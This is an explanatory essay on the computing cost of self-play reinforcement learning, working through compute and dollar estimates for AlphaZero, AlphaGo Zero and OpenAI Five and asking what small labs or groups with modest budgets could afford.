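# The computing cost of large-scale self-play and what small groups can afford

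## Self-play and how its cost is counted

Self-play trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system against copies or earlier versions of itself. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, learned this way to compete with human experts. Three later systems made the method famous. DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play chess, shogi and Go, and AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019.

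In self-play, a program generates its own training examples by playing games, often many millions of them, whereas people supply the examples in much of machine learning. The developer therefore pays for computing time instead of data. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists heavy computing requirements among the method's limitations. The cost determines whether only a few rich companies can afford self-play or whether a small lab or a rogue group can too. Published figures are hard to use in judging this without knowing what each one includes.

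### One round of the loop

AlphaZero is the clearest example. It is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values (parameters). For any board position, the network computes a probability for each possible move and an estimate, between −1 and +1, of how the game will end. Training starts from random parameters, so the first games are nearly random. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one round of training as follows.

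1. The program plays a game against itself, choosing the moves for both sides. Before each move it runs a tree search: it looks ahead through possible continuations, with the network's outputs as a guide. AlphaZero ran 800 such simulations per move in training. The search produces a revised set of move probabilities, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
2. At the end of the game the rules settle the score: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. The program stores the positions of the game together with the search's probabilities and the final score.
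3. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the network's outputs move closer to the stored results.
4. The updated network plays the next games.

The third step minimises a single quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate of it, so the first term grows with the error in that estimate. The network's move probabilities are p and the search's are π, and the second term shrinks as p approaches π. The last term, with a small constant c, keeps the parameters θ from growing too large. Over many rounds, the network learns from the search results, and the improved network makes the next search better.

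Self-play systems share the same cycle of playing, scoring and updating, but the details vary. According to Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, worked in separate rounds of 25,000 games, and a new network took over the playing only if it beat the best earlier one by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero has no such test and always plays with its latest parameters. Systems for video games often use no tree search and rely on a policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely when they led to better results than expected.

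### What self-play replaces

Self-play is attractive to anyone who lacks human data. The original AlphaGo learned first from 160,000 games by expert players. AlphaGo Zero used none, and it trained in days rather than the weeks or months AlphaGo had needed. Plaat attributes this speed to the order in which the program meets problems. A beginner that plays another beginner meets easy problems first and harder ones as both improve, instead of having to learn expert play all at once from masters' games.

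Self-play also saves developers the work of inventing training tasks. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls this work the "problem problem". An agent can become only as clever as its environments demand, and building more environments by hand is as laborious as designing video games. The paper gives the example of a lone player who places black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after that there is nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the exercise becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

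Leibo and colleagues coined the word "autocurriculum" for the sequence of increasingly hard tasks that arises on its own when a learner and its opponents improve together. Each time one side finds a better strategy, the other side has a new problem to solve. The same mechanism drove the well-known hide-and-seek experiment described in *Emergent tool use from multiagent autocurricula* (2020).

An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same strategies without the learner improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that learns to beat rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Leibo and colleagues warn that something similar happens in more complex games when a learner forgets how to beat strategies it once beat. The usual remedy is to keep many varied older versions of the learner as opponents, so part of the computing is used to prevent this forgetting.

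Self-play works only where there is a simulator (a program that runs the game or situation in which the agent trains), a rule that scores the outcome, and an opponent. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of attempts to apply AlphaZero-style methods to other problems, finds that many of those problems have only one player, so it is unclear what self-play would mean for them.

### Units of computing

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. Because these totals are so large, researchers often use a bigger unit, the PFLOP/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Although its name includes "per second", it measures a total amount of computation, just as a kilowatt-hour measures an amount of energy.

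A chip-hour is one processor, usually a GPU (a graphics chip that also suits neural networks) or a TPU (Google's own chip for neural networks), used for one hour. Chip-hours are the easiest unit to convert to money, because cloud companies rent out processors by the hour. The number of FLOP is the chip-hours multiplied by the chip's peak FLOP per hour and by its utilization, the share of that peak it reaches in practice. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, suggests a utilization of 30% to 40% where a developer has not published one.

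AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, makes a convenient small example. Two graphics cards trained it in about five and a half days, which comes to 264 chip-hours. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) takes a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second for each card and a utilization of 33%:

2 chips × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.58 × 10¹² × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Dividing that by 8.64 × 10¹⁹ gives 0.0058 PFLOP/s-days. A count of chip-hours means little unless the chip is named, because a faster chip does the same arithmetic in less time. For the V100, a later data-centre chip from Nvidia, Epoch AI gives a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and, in a worked example, uses a utilization of 30%. At that rate, the arithmetic that took AlexNet 264 chip-hours would take fewer than four, and a full PFLOP/s-day would take about 640.

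FLOP figures are also rough. OpenAI aimed only for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Some authors count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two, which can double or halve a total.

### Elo ratings

The usual measure of what the computing bought is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts how often each wins. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

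expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Take a gap of 200 points. Then 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.32, or 0.76: about 76 points from 100 games. With a gap of 400 points it is 0.91.

Only differences between ratings carry meaning, so the scale needs a reference point. Silver and colleagues tied theirs to publicly available ratings of existing programs and computed AlphaZero's training curve from games at one second per move. They also note that frequent draws between strong chess programs compress the scale, so a 100-point gain in chess is not equivalent to one in Go. Giving each player a single rating also assumes that players can be ranked in a single order. Leibo and colleagues cite an analysis that found rock-paper-scissors cycles between versions of AlphaGo and Zen, an older Go program. Where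 such cycles occur, a higher rating does not guarantee a win against every lower-rated opponent.

### Why published costs disagree

Honest reports of the same system's cost can differ widely, partly because some leave out game generation, the part of training that plays the games rather than updating the network from them. In systems with tree search, game generation is by far the larger part. AlphaZero's search needed up to 800 passes through the network to choose one move. Learning once from the resulting position takes about as much arithmetic as three passes, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb that the backward calculation takes twice as much computation as the forward one. DeepMind divided its chips accordingly, using 5,000 TPUs to play games and 64 newer-generation TPUs to update the network.

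Outsiders had to estimate the cost of self-play, the larger part of AlphaGo Zero's computing cost, because DeepMind did not report how many machines it used. It did report 4.9 million games in 72 hours, about 0.4 seconds per move and four TPUs per machine. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) assumes an average of 211 moves per game, which gives about 414 million seconds of machine time. Fitting that into 72 hours, or 259,200 seconds, would take about 1,595 machines with 6,380 TPUs. At Google's March 2018 rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, this would cost about $3 million. The same method gives about $35 million for a longer run of 40 days with a larger network. DeepMind probably paid less than these rental prices because it belongs to Google's parent company.

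Compute counts can also omit the processors that run the simulator. In Go, the simulator is a short set of rules and takes very little computing. Dota 2 is a full commercial video game, and OpenAI had to run many copies of it at once on ordinary processors (CPUs), whose work a count of GPU operations misses. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports 770 ± 50 PFLOP/s-days for OpenAI Five, but this covers only the GPUs that updated the network, which made up roughly 30% of the spending. The paper attributes another 30% to GPUs that chose the moves during play, 30% to CPUs that ran the games, and 10% to overhead. A dollar estimate based only on the 770 figure would therefore leave out about 70% of the spending.

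Finally, the reported figure normally covers only the final run, the single training run that produced the published system, rather than the whole project. It leaves out small trial studies, failed runs and idle machines. Berner and colleagues say the field has traditionally done this because the final run is so much easier to count. The final run is harder to define for OpenAI Five. Its developers kept one training run going for ten months while the game and the network changed, and carried over the learned parameters each time. Their total still excludes everything before they last started from scratch.

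They later trained a second agent, Rerun, without any such changes during training, and it took 150 ± 5 PFLOP/s-days, about a fifth as much. This difference may matter more to small groups than the other two, because a group that copies a finished, published design needs roughly the smaller amount of compute, while a group that has to find the design itself needs the larger amount plus the compute for all the unrecorded experiments.

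### Three budgets

Among small actors, an individual or a cell might spend up to $10,000 on computing, a small lab up to $1 million, and a well-funded group up to $100 million. At 2018 rental prices, the three-day AlphaGo Zero run would have cost three times the small lab's limit, and the 40-day run about a third of the well-funded group's limit.

Prices and methods have changed since then. Eric Jang, a former robotics researcher at Google who rebuilt AlphaGo as a private project, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Eric Jang* (2026) that work which once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes "a few thousand dollars of rented compute", which an individual could afford. But Jang was working on Go, where the simulator costs almost nothing to run and others have already published the methods. A video game is more expensive to simulate, and for a real conflict there may be no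 adequate simulator at any price. The questions for each budget are therefore which of AlphaZero, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and their cheaper successors it could pay for, and whether owning such a system would matter to anyone outside the game.

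## AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

DeepMind published AlphaZero twice, and some of the figures differ. The 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues describes the training budget more fully. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a longer training run for Go and stricter matches. The algorithm is essentially the same in both. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game but used nearly the same settings for all three.

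### How the search improves on the network

AlphaZero's search starts from the network's guess at the move probabilities and the game's result. In chess, the network's output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of the illegal ones to zero. The search improves on the guess by running many simulations, each with three steps.

1. The simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree of positions examined so far. At each point it favours moves that earlier simulations rarely tried, that the network considers probable, and that have led to high estimated values.
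2. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it. If the game is already over there, the rules supply the score and the network has nothing to do.
3. The program adds this value to the running average of every move on the path, which changes where the next simulation goes.

After 800 simulations, the program counts how often it tried each move from the current position. If N(a) is the count for move a, the search's probability for that move is

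π(a) = N(a) / (sum of N over all moves)

If three moves receive 400, 240 and 160 visits, their search probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. During training, the program picks its move at random with these probabilities. It also adds noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that it keeps trying unfamiliar moves. In matches, it plays the move with the most visits.

The same example illustrates the loss, (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖². Suppose the network had given the three moves probabilities p of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and estimated the result at v = 0.2, and the player to move went on to win, so z = 1. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second, with natural logarithms, is 1.25, and would fall to its minimum of 1.03 if p equalled π. Training therefore pushes v towards 1 and p towards 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A single evaluation by the updated network then comes closer to the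 result that previously took 800 evaluations.

Averaging also makes the search tolerant of the network's mistakes. Silver and colleagues argue in the preprint that errors tend to cancel out when a program averages over many positions. Stockfish, the champion chess program that AlphaZero later played, instead used alpha-beta search, which assumes each side picks its best move at every point and skips lines that cannot affect the choice. With that method, one badly misjudged position can determine the move. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second in its matches, against 70 million for Stockfish, but did far more arithmetic on each one.

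### The training budget

The 5,000 TPUs that played the games were first-generation chips. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes this chip as an accelerator for inference, which means running networks that are already trained. It works mainly with 8-bit numbers, which are too coarse for the small adjustments that training requires. Second-generation TPUs handled the training, in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each.

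The preprint lists 64 TPUs for training, while the 2018 paper lists 16. Google mounted second-generation TPU chips on boards of four, so both numbers may describe the same hardware, counted in chips in the preprint and in boards in the 2018 paper.

The first three rows below come from the preprint, and the last two follow from them.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
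| Games played | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Search time per move | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |
| TPU-hours for game generation | 45,000 | 60,000 | 170,000 |
| Implied moves per game | 92 | 113 | 146 |

For chess, 5,000 chips running for 32,400 seconds give 162 million chip-seconds. At 40 milliseconds per move, that is enough for about 4 billion moves, or 92 for each of the 44 million games, counting each side's turn as one move. This calculation assumes that each chip handled one search at a time. AlphaZero's speed in matches supports that assumption. It examined 80,000 positions a second on four chips, or 20,000 per chip, which is the same rate as 800 simulations in 40 milliseconds.

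Search greatly increases the computation needed to play. A program that took its moves straight from the network would need 92 evaluations for an average chess game, while AlphaZero needed up to 73,600. Its 700,000 training steps used 2.9 billion positions, fewer than the 4 billion that the games produced, so the network learned from the average position less than once. If learning from a position takes as much arithmetic as three evaluations, the chess run used about 380 times as much arithmetic for playing as for learning.

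The number of training steps is a poor guide to the computing time a run needs. Silver and colleagues trained the Go network for 700,000 steps in both the preprint and the 2018 paper, but this took 34 hours in the preprint and 13 days in the paper. With 5,000 TPUs playing games throughout, the longer run used 1.56 million TPU-hours for self-play, about nine times the preprint's figure.

At the 2018 rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, game generation would have cost about $290,000 for chess, $1.1 million for the shorter Go run and $10 million for the longer one. These rough figures are probably too high, because Google did not rent out first-generation TPUs and the price is for a second-generation board with four chips. Even at this price, the chess run falls within the $1 million limit of a small lab.

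That lab would also need to know the right settings. AlphaZero reused search settings that DeepMind had already tuned for AlphaGo Zero through automated trials, and AlphaZero's budget excludes that tuning. But a group copying the finished design would probably not need many attempts, since the 2018 paper reports similar performance in all of DeepMind's independent runs.

### Results against Stockfish and Elmo

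AlphaZero overtook its opponents well before training ended. According to DeepMind (2018), it overtook Stockfish in chess after four hours, Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, after two hours, and the version of AlphaGo that beat the Go player Lee Sedol after 30 hours. These comparisons used games at one second per move. In chess, four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 TPU-hours, less than half of the run.

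In the preprint's longer match, with one minute per move, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 of those games as White and three as Black. Against Elmo, it won 90 games, drew two and lost eight.

The chess result is less lopsided than it looks. According to *truth from zero* (2017), a score of 64 to 36 corresponds to a difference of only about 100 Elo points. By the same formula, the shogi result corresponds to about 400. The post also describes widespread criticism of the match conditions. Stockfish had to spend a minute on every move, whether the move was obvious or critical. It also played without its usual library of opening moves or its tables of perfect play for endings with few pieces.

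The 2018 matches addressed several of these objections. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of 57.5% and a lead of about 52 Elo points. Silver and colleagues also report clear wins against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening library. AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo.

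Differences in hardware make such comparisons difficult. AlphaZero played on four TPUs as well as 44 CPU cores, and Stockfish could not have used TPUs. The Chessprogramming wiki mentions that AlphaZero may have had a hardware advantage in the first match. Yet AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, and it won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time.

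AlphaZero's practical benefit to chess players outside DeepMind was small, because Stockfish was free, ran on ordinary processors and was already far stronger than any human. AlphaZero's contribution was a method that reached this level in chess, shogi and Go without expert knowledge beyond the rules.

### How many operations the chess run took

DeepMind did not give a total in FLOP for AlphaZero, but its figures allow two estimates. The simpler one multiplies chips by speed and time. Jouppi and colleagues give the first-generation TPU a peak of 92 trillion operations a second, so the nine-hour chess run could have used at most

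5,000 chips × 92 × 10¹² operations per second × 32,400 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²² FLOP

This figure is an upper bound, because no chip runs at peak speed all the time. At Epoch AI's default utilization of 30% to 40%, the total would be 4.5 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²¹.

The other estimate counts the work itself, beginning with the cost of one network evaluation. AlphaZero used the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero. In each layer, the network calculates 256 numbers for every square of the board. As a blog analysis titled *AlphaGo Zero* explains, each number depends on a patch of 3 × 3 squares in the layer before, with 256 numbers per square. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, one layer on a chessboard takes

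64 squares × 256 numbers × (3 × 3 × 256) inputs × 2 ≈ 7.5 × 10⁷ FLOP

The smaller AlphaGo Zero network has 20 blocks of layers, or about 40 layers in all. If AlphaZero's network was the same size, one evaluation took about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP. The whole run then comes to

44 million games × 92 moves × 800 simulations × 3 × 10⁹ FLOP ≈ 10²² FLOP

This is two-thirds of the theoretical peak, which is high but possible for a chip designed for this kind of calculation. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, since simulations that end in a finished game need no evaluation. The two methods are also not fully independent, because the guess of 92 moves per game came from the number of chips and the training time. The peak speed does limit that guess, however, since the chips would have had to exceed it if games averaged more than about 140 moves.

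A fair range is therefore 5 × 10²¹ to 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, with 10²² as the working figure. That is about 116 PFLOP/s-days, or about 74,000 chip-hours on V100s at 30% utilization.

The 2018 paper describes a first-generation TPU as roughly similar in speed, when running a network, to a Titan V, a high-end graphics card of the time. The 45,000 TPU-hours for chess would then be about 45,000 card-hours, or nearly eight months on eight cards. The work is easy to divide because the games do not depend on one another. In a forum discussion, *AlphaZero beats AlphaGo Zero, Stockfish, and Elmo*, the programmer Rémi Coulom estimated that about 100 volunteers with home graphics cards could repeat the experiment in a few months. The Leela Chess Zero project later used volunteers in this way.

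### Why Epoch AI lists a much smaller figure

A table of AI systems from Epoch AI puts AlphaZero's training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a hundredth of the working figure. The same row lists 5,064 chips, 5,000 for playing games and 64 for learning. These entries are inconsistent, because if all 5,064 chips had done only 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP between them over nine hours, each would have run at less than 1% of a first-generation TPU's peak.

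The figure does fit the 64 learning chips alone. With 180 trillion operations a second, which was Google's advertised peak for a second-generation TPU board, and a utilization of 30%, their nine hours of work come to

64 × 180 × 10¹² × 32,400 seconds × 0.30 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The match is only weak evidence, because both the speed and the utilization are assumed. The total may be too high for the learning alone, since learning from 2.9 billion positions takes only about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if each position requires as much arithmetic as three evaluations. This fourfold gap would disappear if the 64 TPUs were single chips, because 180 trillion FLOP per second is the speed of a four-chip board.

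AlphaGo Zero provides stronger evidence. Epoch AI's table lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Its larger network had about 80 layers on a board of 361 points, so by the method used above for chess, one evaluation took about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. DeepMind trained that network for 3.1 million steps of 2,048 positions. The learning therefore took

3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which is the listed figure, with nothing left over for the 29 million games.

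Epoch AI used to count differently. In April 2024 Rahman, Owen and You, in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, placed AlphaGo Zero and a related system, AlphaGo Master, above 10²³ FLOP and called them the first two models to pass that mark. The newer entry for AlphaGo Zero is at least 150 times lower, but the older figure agrees better with other estimates. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, cites OpenAI's finding that AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, which would be about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

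Counting only the learning makes the comparison between AlphaGo Zero and AlexNet more even, because AlexNet's total leaves out the work of the people who took and labelled its photographs. But anyone who wants to train a system like AlphaGo Zero has to pay for generating the games too. The choice also matters for regulation because, as Rahman and colleagues note, the EU AI Act ties reporting requirements to training compute. Counting only the learning would leave out about 99% of the computation in AlphaZero's chess run.

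### AlphaGo Zero, the costlier predecessor

The network in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run had twice as many layers as the one in the three-day run. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, the shorter run used 1,600 simulations per move, twice as many as AlphaZero used.

The method used for chess, applied to 4.9 million games of 211 moves, gives about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP for the three-day run. The 40-day run comes to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP if it also used 1,600 simulations per move. This is roughly twice OpenAI's estimate and more than 30 times the figure for AlphaZero in chess. Most of the difference from chess arises because a Go board has five to six times as many points as a chessboard has squares, Go games last more than twice as long, and the larger network has twice as many layers.

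The dollar figures are less certain than the operation counts. The estimates of $3 million and $35 million in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* assume that every game occupied a machine with four TPUs. The blog analysis *AlphaGo Zero* used nearly the same data, with 250 moves per game, but estimated about 2,000 TPUs instead of 6,380 because it assumed one TPU per game.

AlphaZero's speed in Go makes the lower estimate of one chip per game more likely for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, or 4,000 a second. AlphaZero ran 800 in 0.2 seconds, which is the same rate, apparently on a single chip and with the same kind of network. If AlphaGo Zero also used one chip per game, its three-day run would have cost about $750,000 at the same rental price, and its 40-day run about $9 million. A small lab with $1 million could then have afforded the shorter run even in 2018,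 but it would have had to find thousands of suitable chips to finish in three days.

AlphaZero's results in Go show the value of exploiting a game's particular properties. A rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero did not do this, because chess and shogi lack the same symmetry. In the 2018 paper, it won 61% of its games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, but only after 13 days of training.

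Go programmers started looking for ways to reduce the computation almost as soon as AlphaGo Zero appeared. In an October 2017 mailing-list thread, *Zero performance* (2017), Álvaro Begué suggested using 20 blocks instead of 40 and 128 numbers per point instead of 256. Halving the number of layers halves the computation per evaluation, and halving the width of each layer divides it by four, because each layer then has half as many outputs and each output has half as many inputs. Together, the changes reduce the computation about eightfold. Begué also suggested starting on a 9 × 9 board, where games are shorter and a program probably needs fewer than 1,600 evaluations to choose a good move.

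## OpenAI Five in Dota 2

Simulating Dota 2 takes far more computation than simulating chess or Go. The game, which Valve released in 2013, has hundreds of thousands of lines of game logic. Two teams of five play in real time. Each player controls a character called a hero, collects gold to buy equipment, and helps the team destroy the main building in the opponents' base. OpenAI Five controlled all five heroes on a team, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

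### What one game costs

A match lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, which gives each hero

45 × 60 × 30 / 4 ≈ 20,000 decisions per game

In self-play the network controls all ten heroes, so a game of Dota 2 needs about 200,000 network evaluations, even without a tree search. An average AlphaZero chess game needs at most 73,600.

Each decision is also more complicated. At every step the network received about 16,000 numbers describing the game and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero, compared with about 35 legal moves for a chess player. Dota 2 also has hidden information, because a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. The network therefore needed a memory, and most of its 159 million parameters belonged to an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one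 step to the next.

According to OpenAI (2018), the Dota 2 engine takes milliseconds to compute one frame, while a chess or Go engine needs nanoseconds per step. The developers ran each game at about half its normal speed because this let them run slightly more than twice as many games in parallel. A 45-minute match therefore took about 90 minutes. An early version of the system used 128,000 processor cores and played 180 years of Dota 2 per day, which is about what one half-speed game per core would give. By comparison, an average AlphaZero chess game took less than four seconds on one TPU.

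OpenAI gave the network lists of numbers instead of the screen images that human players see. Using images would have required even more computing, since rendering them alone would have taken thousands of GPUs.

### Four kinds of machine

OpenAI divided the work among four groups of machines.

1. CPUs ran the games.
2. Forward-pass GPUs ran the network on the current state of each game and returned the heroes' actions. They handled about 60 requests at a time.
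3. Optimizer GPUs collected the game data and adjusted the network's parameters.
4. A controller stored the parameters. The optimizers sent it a new version after every 32 adjustments, and the forward-pass GPUs regularly fetched the latest one.

The table gives the size of each group for OpenAI Five, the later Rerun, and the small runs OpenAI used to test individual settings. A timestep is one decision point in a game, and the batch is the amount of data used for each adjustment.

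| | OpenAI Five | Rerun | Small test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs running games | 80,000–172,800 | 51,200 | 6,400 |
| Forward-pass GPUs | 500–1,440 | 512 | 64 |
| Optimizer GPUs | 480–1,536 | 512 | 64 |
| Batch (timesteps) | 0.98–3.1 million | 0.98 million | 0.12 million |

Rerun had one forward-pass GPU and one optimizer GPU for every 100 CPUs. If each CPU ran one game, a 90-minute game used about 54 seconds of time on each type of GPU.

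### Learning without a search

Without search results to imitate, OpenAI Five learned by a policy gradient, in a version called proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each decision, the method estimates the advantage A, which is how much more reward followed than the network had predicted. It then compares the action's new probability with its probability at the time of the game. If r is the ratio of the two, training maximises the average of

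min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" replaces any r below 0.8 or above 1.2 with the nearest limit. Suppose a hero attacked with a probability of 0.10 and the result was better than expected. Training makes the attack more likely next time, but raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further gain. The limit keeps a few lucky games from changing the network too much.

A decision in Dota 2 may pay off only many minutes later. Training multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. The developers describe the effect as a time horizon:

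H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. A γ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. When the developers continued training a skilled agent with horizons of six to twelve minutes, it improved further. They had expected to need new algorithms for planning this far ahead. OpenAI (2019) concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale."

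In 80% of the training games, the current version played against itself. In the other 20% it played against earlier versions, to prevent forgetting. AlphaStar used a more elaborate league of opponents for the same purpose. OpenAI Five gave each old version i a score q, and chose it with a probability p proportional to e^q. If the current agent beat that version, its score fell by

0.01 / (N × p)

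where N is the number of old versions. If the old version won, its score stayed the same. Opponents that had become too easy gradually dropped out of the selection, and those that could still win stayed in.

### Rewards designed by hand

A win or loss gives very little information about the 20,000 decisions in a game, so the developers added rewards for things that players generally consider good. A win was worth 5 points to each hero, destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6, and a hero lost 1 point for dying. Each unit of gold was worth 0.006 points, so before three adjustments to the rewards, 1,000 gold counted for more than a win.

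The first adjustment subtracted the opposing team's average reward, because Dota 2 is a zero-sum game, in which one team's gain is the other's loss. The second reduced every reward except the one for winning as the game went on, because heroes grow much stronger and would otherwise earn most of their reward near the end. After 30 minutes, these rewards had fallen to about a fifth of their original value.

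The third adjustment, "team spirit", shared rewards among teammates. With a team spirit of τ, a hero that earned ρ received

(1 − τ) × ρ + τ × (team average)

If one hero earned 10 points and its four teammates earned none, a τ of 0.3 gave that hero 7.6 points and the others 0.6 each. Low values of τ worked better early in training, when each hero still had to learn the basics. OpenAI later raised τ to 1.

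These rewards saved a great deal of computing. When OpenAI rewarded an earlier one-against-one Dota 2 program only for winning, it learned about ten times more slowly and reached the level of semi-professionals, below OpenAI's best one-against-one program. In a small test of the five-player game, an agent that learned only from wins and losses still beat a hand-written program consistently, but it also needed much more training data. The developers based the rewards on their own familiarity with Dota 2 and hardly changed them afterwards. A group working on a less familiar problem might lack such knowledge and have to pay for more games.

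### What the 770 PFLOP/s-days leave out

OpenAI Five's final run began on 30 June 2018 and ended on 22 April 2019. It included 180 days of training, spread over ten months because of restarts and returns to earlier versions. By the match against OG, it had used 770 ± 50 PFLOP/s-days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains in an appendix that the developers calculated this figure by multiplying the number of parameter updates by the number of optimizer GPUs and the arithmetic each GPU did per update. The formula omits the forward-pass GPUs and the CPUs, so the total covers only about 30% of the spending.

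Epoch AI's table lists the same number as 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, with a hardware count of 1,536, the largest number of optimizer GPUs. As with AlphaZero, the entry seems to count only the learning. Leaving out self-play matters much less here in FLOP terms, because OpenAI Five evaluated each situation only once to choose an action, while AlphaZero used up to 800 evaluations. Learning took about three times as much arithmetic as that one evaluation, so the forward-pass GPUs added only about a third, for a total of roughly 1,000 PFLOP/s-days.

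OpenAI did not publish what it spent on training OpenAI Five. The best available prices come from a 2018 forum discussion, in which the pseudonymous writer gwern quoted a Google employee as giving prices of just under $400 an hour for 256 GPUs and $1,280 an hour for 128,000 CPUs. That is about $1.56 per GPU-hour and one cent per CPU-hour. Rerun lasted 55 days, so its 1,024 GPUs would have cost about $2.1 million and its CPUs $0.7 million. With 10% for overhead, the total is about $3 million. If cost scales with compute, the original run cost about $16 million. Both totals are rough, because the GPU price is for one particular model and OpenAI may have used others or received a discount.

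OpenAI had expected to need far more. According to court emails described in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Microsoft in August 2017 to support the five-player project and estimated the computing at about $300 million at list prices. Big customers could pay much less. OpenAI was already renting Microsoft's GPUs for $0.24 an hour, against a list price of $1.15. GeekWire reports that Microsoft declined Altman's request and OpenAI went to Google. OpenAI had yet to design the project when Altman made the estimate, so it is poor evidence of what the training cost, but it does show how uncertain such a budget is before anyone has found a method that works.

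### Surgery on a running model

The developers kept adding heroes, items and inputs during the run, and Valve kept changing the game. The developers used a method they called surgery to carry over what the network had learned after each change.

Adding units to a layer is the simplest case. Suppose one layer computes y from its inputs and the next computes z = W × y + b. The developers gave the new units in the first layer random incoming weights, but set the weights from those units to the next layer to zero:

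new W = [W 0]

The enlarged network then computes exactly the same z as before, and further training changes the zeros wherever the new units are useful. Doubling the width of the LSTM was harder, because its units also feed back into themselves. For this, the developers used small random weights, as large as possible without noticeably reducing the agent's skill. The doubling, in August 2018, increased the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters.

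OpenAI Five lost two public matches at The International, the game's main tournament. OpenAI reports that the version that later beat OG had used eight times as much training compute as the one that lost, but had only 4.5 times as much playing time (45,000 years, up from 10,000). The later version's larger network probably explains much of the difference, since it needed more arithmetic for every game.

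The developers performed more than twenty successful surgeries in ten months. The last major one adapted the agent to a new version of the game shortly before the match against OG. They estimate that training from scratch twenty times, at two months each, would have taken 40 months, though they would probably have made fewer changes.

### Rerun

After the match, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, from random parameters, using the final network architecture and the final version of the game. Training took about two months and used 150 ± 5 PFLOP/s-days of compute, about 20% of what the original training used. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the developers stopped training it.

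The original run used much of its computing on smaller networks, outdated versions of the game and settings that the developers later abandoned. The developers had too little computing to test changes in separate experiments, so they tried many of them on the main run. In the last days before The International, they repeatedly changed the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) in the hope of a sudden improvement. Rerun followed a simple schedule that changed only four settings. The continual surgery may also have done lasting harm, since the original agent stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun reached.

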